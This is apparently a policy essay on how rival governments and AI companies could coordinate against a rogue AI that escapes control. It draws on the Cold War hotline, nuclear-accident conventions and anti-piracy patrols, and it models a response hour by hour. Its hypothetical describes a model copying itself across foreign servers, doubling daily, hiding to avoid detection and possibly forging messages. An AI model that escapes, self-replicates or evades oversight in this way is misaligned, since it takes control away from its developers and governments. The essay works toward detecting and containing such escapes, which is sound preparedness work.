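During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which began working that August. It carried text because leaders speaking by telephone might misunderstand each other. Operators sent test messages every hour. The agreement specified the equipment, the route and who would maintain each end, but left the leaders to decide when to use it.

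The United States and the Soviet Union used the hotline repeatedly during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to explain that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were on a rescue mission, before Soviet commanders had to guess their purpose. This did not require either side to trust the other's intentions in general.

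A less famous agreement from 1971 is a better model for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also promised to do everything it could to make it harmless. Both promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems. The agreement set a threshold for notification, a first response and a rule for incidents of unknown origin. The US–China channel still has none of these, but the 1971 agreement came eight years after the hotline, so there is some hope that the new channel will gain such rules too.

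A hotline helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse a call to show displeasure. China and the United States could make this less tempting by sending AI alerts to technical staff who are always on duty, so that answering would not look like a political concession.

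### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, a country must immediately notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), any other country that an accident may affect. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each member also names a contact point that is available at all hours.

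The threshold for notice is a release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. A similar rule for AI could require notice whenever a developer loses control of a model that may have reached computers abroad. No one would have to prove what goals the model had or how dangerous it was.

The convention covers only notification. Governments adopted a second convention at the same time, under which a country can ask for help and others decide what they can offer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan reported to the IAEA, which passed the information to other governments. But in 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French investigators traced its probable origin to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country has accepted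 responsibility.

Other countries could measure the ruthenium, but outsiders might have nothing to measure if a rogue AI stayed on Birch's servers or in a government data centre. So a notification treaty for AI would work best alongside an independent way to detect escapes, such as inspections or cloud companies telling each other about unusual account patterns.

### Rival navies against Somali pirates

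From 2008, warships from the European Union, NATO, the United States, China, India, Japan and Russia patrolled the waters off Somalia without a joint commander. Officers met regularly in Bahrain to avoid duplicating work, shared an unclassified chat system, and recommended a single corridor through the Gulf of Aden for merchant ships. From 2012, China, India and Japan also coordinated the timetables of their escorted convoys.

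The navies used these arrangements daily. The International Maritime Bureau counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011 and 15 in 2013. Naval patrols were only part of the reason for the decline, because many merchant ships had also begun to carry armed guards and follow better security practices.

Navies fighting piracy off Somalia had much of the consent they needed before any particular attack. International law lets any country's warship seize a pirate vessel on the high seas, and UN Security Council resolutions let navies enter Somali waters with the consent of Somalia's transitional government. Defenders against a rogue AI have no equivalent consent in place. Nearly every server belongs to somebody and, unlike a ship on the high seas, is in some country's territory.

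Piracy was also an easy danger for rivals to cooperate against, because the navies revealed little to one another by escorting cargo ships, and the pirates could offer China nothing it couldn't get by escorting its own ships. The case therefore supports only a limited lesson, that rivals can agree on routes, times and a common chat system while each keeps command of its own forces. Alder and Birch could similarly divide up the search for copies without giving each other access to their networks.

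### Who decides, who pays and who consents

Plans for a loss-of-control emergency have to cover both accidents and hostile acts. In an accident like July's, the developer knows the model best, wants it stopped and can agree to shut it down, so it makes sense for the developer to lead. If somebody stole the model or released it deliberately, the person with the best information may be a suspect. An outside body would then have to lead, and might need a court order to enter the owner's systems.

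Nobody may know at first which case they are in, so a joint plan could begin with steps that suit both, such as preserving logs, searching for copies and isolating affected machines, and leave the question of blame until later. RAND's work on preparedness supports a similar approach, with its emphasis on shared definitions and clear escalation procedures.

RAND researchers have also examined drastic options for a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. One is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics below. Another is to shut down the internet, and a third is to release specialised software or AI to hunt the rogue AI. These options pose very different problems of consent.

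A nuclear-armed state could order the explosions alone, although other countries would suffer much of the damage and might think a nuclear war had begun. Shutting down the internet would need the help of network operators in nearly every country, and would also cut the defenders' own communications. The hunting software would have to enter computers without their owners' consent, and C could easily mistake A's hunter for another rogue.

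When one actor can take a drastic step alone, the danger shifts from everybody waiting to somebody acting by mistake. Suppose five states could each act, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the step is necessary. The chance that at least one acts by mistake is 23 per cent. If any three must agree before the step is taken, the chance of a mistaken step falls to about 0.1 per cent.

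But a rule that requires agreement can also block a necessary step. If each of five states independently has a 70 per cent chance of recognising the need to act, at least three will recognise it 84 per cent of the time, but all five will do so only 17 per cent of the time. In this example, a majority rule therefore looks better than a veto for drastic measures, though a nuclear-armed state might ignore either. Nobody should need to wait for a vote to take small, reversible steps, such as searching their own servers.

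The arrangements also need a rule on who pays for damage. Under a 1972 treaty on space objects, the country that launches a satellite must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A similar rule would assure C that it could recover some of its losses if a model developed in A caused damage there. But it could also make A's developers reluctant to report an escape, unless prompt notice reduced what they owed.

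Any agreement between A and C leaves out B, where both companies have data centres. At the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with small agreements and gradually building up to a global alert system, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. The governments are less united. Roytburg notes that Trump had just rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while China had launched its own AI cooperation organisation in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

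### The example, hour by hour

Suppose the rogue descends from Birch's model, has 100 copies when Alder first notices the odd accounts, and doubles in number every day. Both companies belong to a voluntary sharing agreement like the Forum's, B has a five-day reporting deadline, and A and C have a channel with no agreed threshold. The right-hand column of the table shows a hypothetical prepared response that combines the Forum's advice, the rules Yuyuan Tantian suggests and features of the older agreements.

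| Hour | Present arrangements | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder's AI reports odd accounts | Alder's AI reports odd accounts |
| 2 | Alder's engineers begin their own inquiry | Alder sends Birch's duty officer the pattern, without customers' names |
| 6 | Alder's lawyers consider whether to tell Birch | Birch finds the pattern in B and C and recognises its own model |
| 8 | No decision | Both companies alert contact points in A, B and C |
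| 12 | No decision | C's engineers find copies on servers in C |
| 24 | Alder sends Birch the pattern | Both companies disconnect the accounts at the same moment |
| 48 | Birch recognises its model and tells only its lawyers | An outside inspector counts surviving copies |
| 96 | Alder briefs officials in A, who suspect C | Engineers keep searching for survivors |
| 120 | A uses the channel, and C asks for proof | Engineers keep searching for survivors |
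| 168 | Birch reports to B on the last permitted day | Companies settle the claims of innocent customers |
| 192 | The earliest likely joint shutdown | Inspections continue |

The rogue AI has 200 copies by hour 24 and 25,600 by hour 192. The slow timetable may be optimistic, since OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to connect their evidence in July.

The prepared response assumes that everything works the first time. If C's officials needed two more days to approve the disconnection, the rogue would have 800 copies, still far fewer than 25,600. If C refused, the companies could clean A and B and restrict traffic from C, but they would have to keep defending against the copies still there.

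Most of the time is saved before any government is involved. Alder can send the pattern at hour 2 only because its lawyers approved the format in advance, which may first require a change in the law. Birch admits at hour 8 that the model is its own because the agreement requires it to. The simultaneous shutdown at hour 24 depends on consents and a compensation scheme that all the parties have already signed.

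### Could a rival use the channel to deceive?

C might suspect that a warning from A was a trick to make it switch off valuable computers. It doesn't have to trust A completely to benefit from the warning, because different requests need different amounts of trust. Let g be the probability that the warning is genuine, b the benefit to C of complying if it is, and c the loss from complying if it is not. C should comply when

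gb > (1 − g)c, or g > c/(b + c).

Suppose A warns C of a rogue AI and asks it to search its own servers for a file. If a needless search does 1 unit of harm and a useful one brings 49 units of benefit, C should search whenever g, the probability that the warning is true, is above 2 per cent. If a shutdown does 50 units of harm when the warning is false and brings 100 units of benefit when it is true, C should shut down only when g is above one third. A government that thinks its rival is lying nine times out of ten should therefore run the search but not shut anything down yet.

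The search can then make up for the missing trust. Suppose it finds the file in 90 per cent of genuine cases and 5 per cent of false ones. If C starts with g at 10 per cent, finding the file raises it to 67 per cent, which justifies the shutdown. But if A could plant the file beforehand in half of the false cases, finding it would raise g only to 17 per cent. C would need evidence that A could not easily have planted, such as records from C's own cloud companies that predate the warning.

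C should also be able to search with its own tools, since a program supplied by A could be spyware. A text description of the file is safer to accept. EconoTimes quotes a similar suggestion from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks cooperation could begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

The rogue AI might forge messages too. The hotline's designers encrypted its messages with keys that each side delivered to the other in advance. A and C could exchange keys in person and keep the link off the ordinary internet. With regular test messages, they would quickly notice if the line had failed.

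### Does a warning reveal weakness?

A warning reveals to a rival that something has gone wrong, and perhaps which model is loose and how well the sender can monitor it. The sender can reveal less by describing the danger without explaining how it found out, as American officials did when they warned Russia about a terrorist attack, but it cannot easily hide that it has lost control of something.

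Silence has its own risk, because the rival may find out anyway. Let e be the cost to A of admitting the escape, and E the cost if C discovers it alone and concludes that A attacked. If d is the probability of that discovery, and A expects no help from C, silence is better for A only when

dE < e.

If the admission would do A 2 units of harm and being falsely accused of an attack would do it 20, A should stay silent only if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. Help from C would strengthen the case for a warning. The Soviet Union gained little from its silence after Chernobyl, because the wind carried radioactive material to Sweden, where it was detected.

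A careful rogue AI creates a worse temptation, since d may be very low while it is hiding. This is also when a warning would do the most good. A and C could lower e by exchanging monthly reports of minor incidents, so a message from A would no longer be an unusual confession. Technical staff would get to know one another, and officials would learn how often each side's alarms were false.
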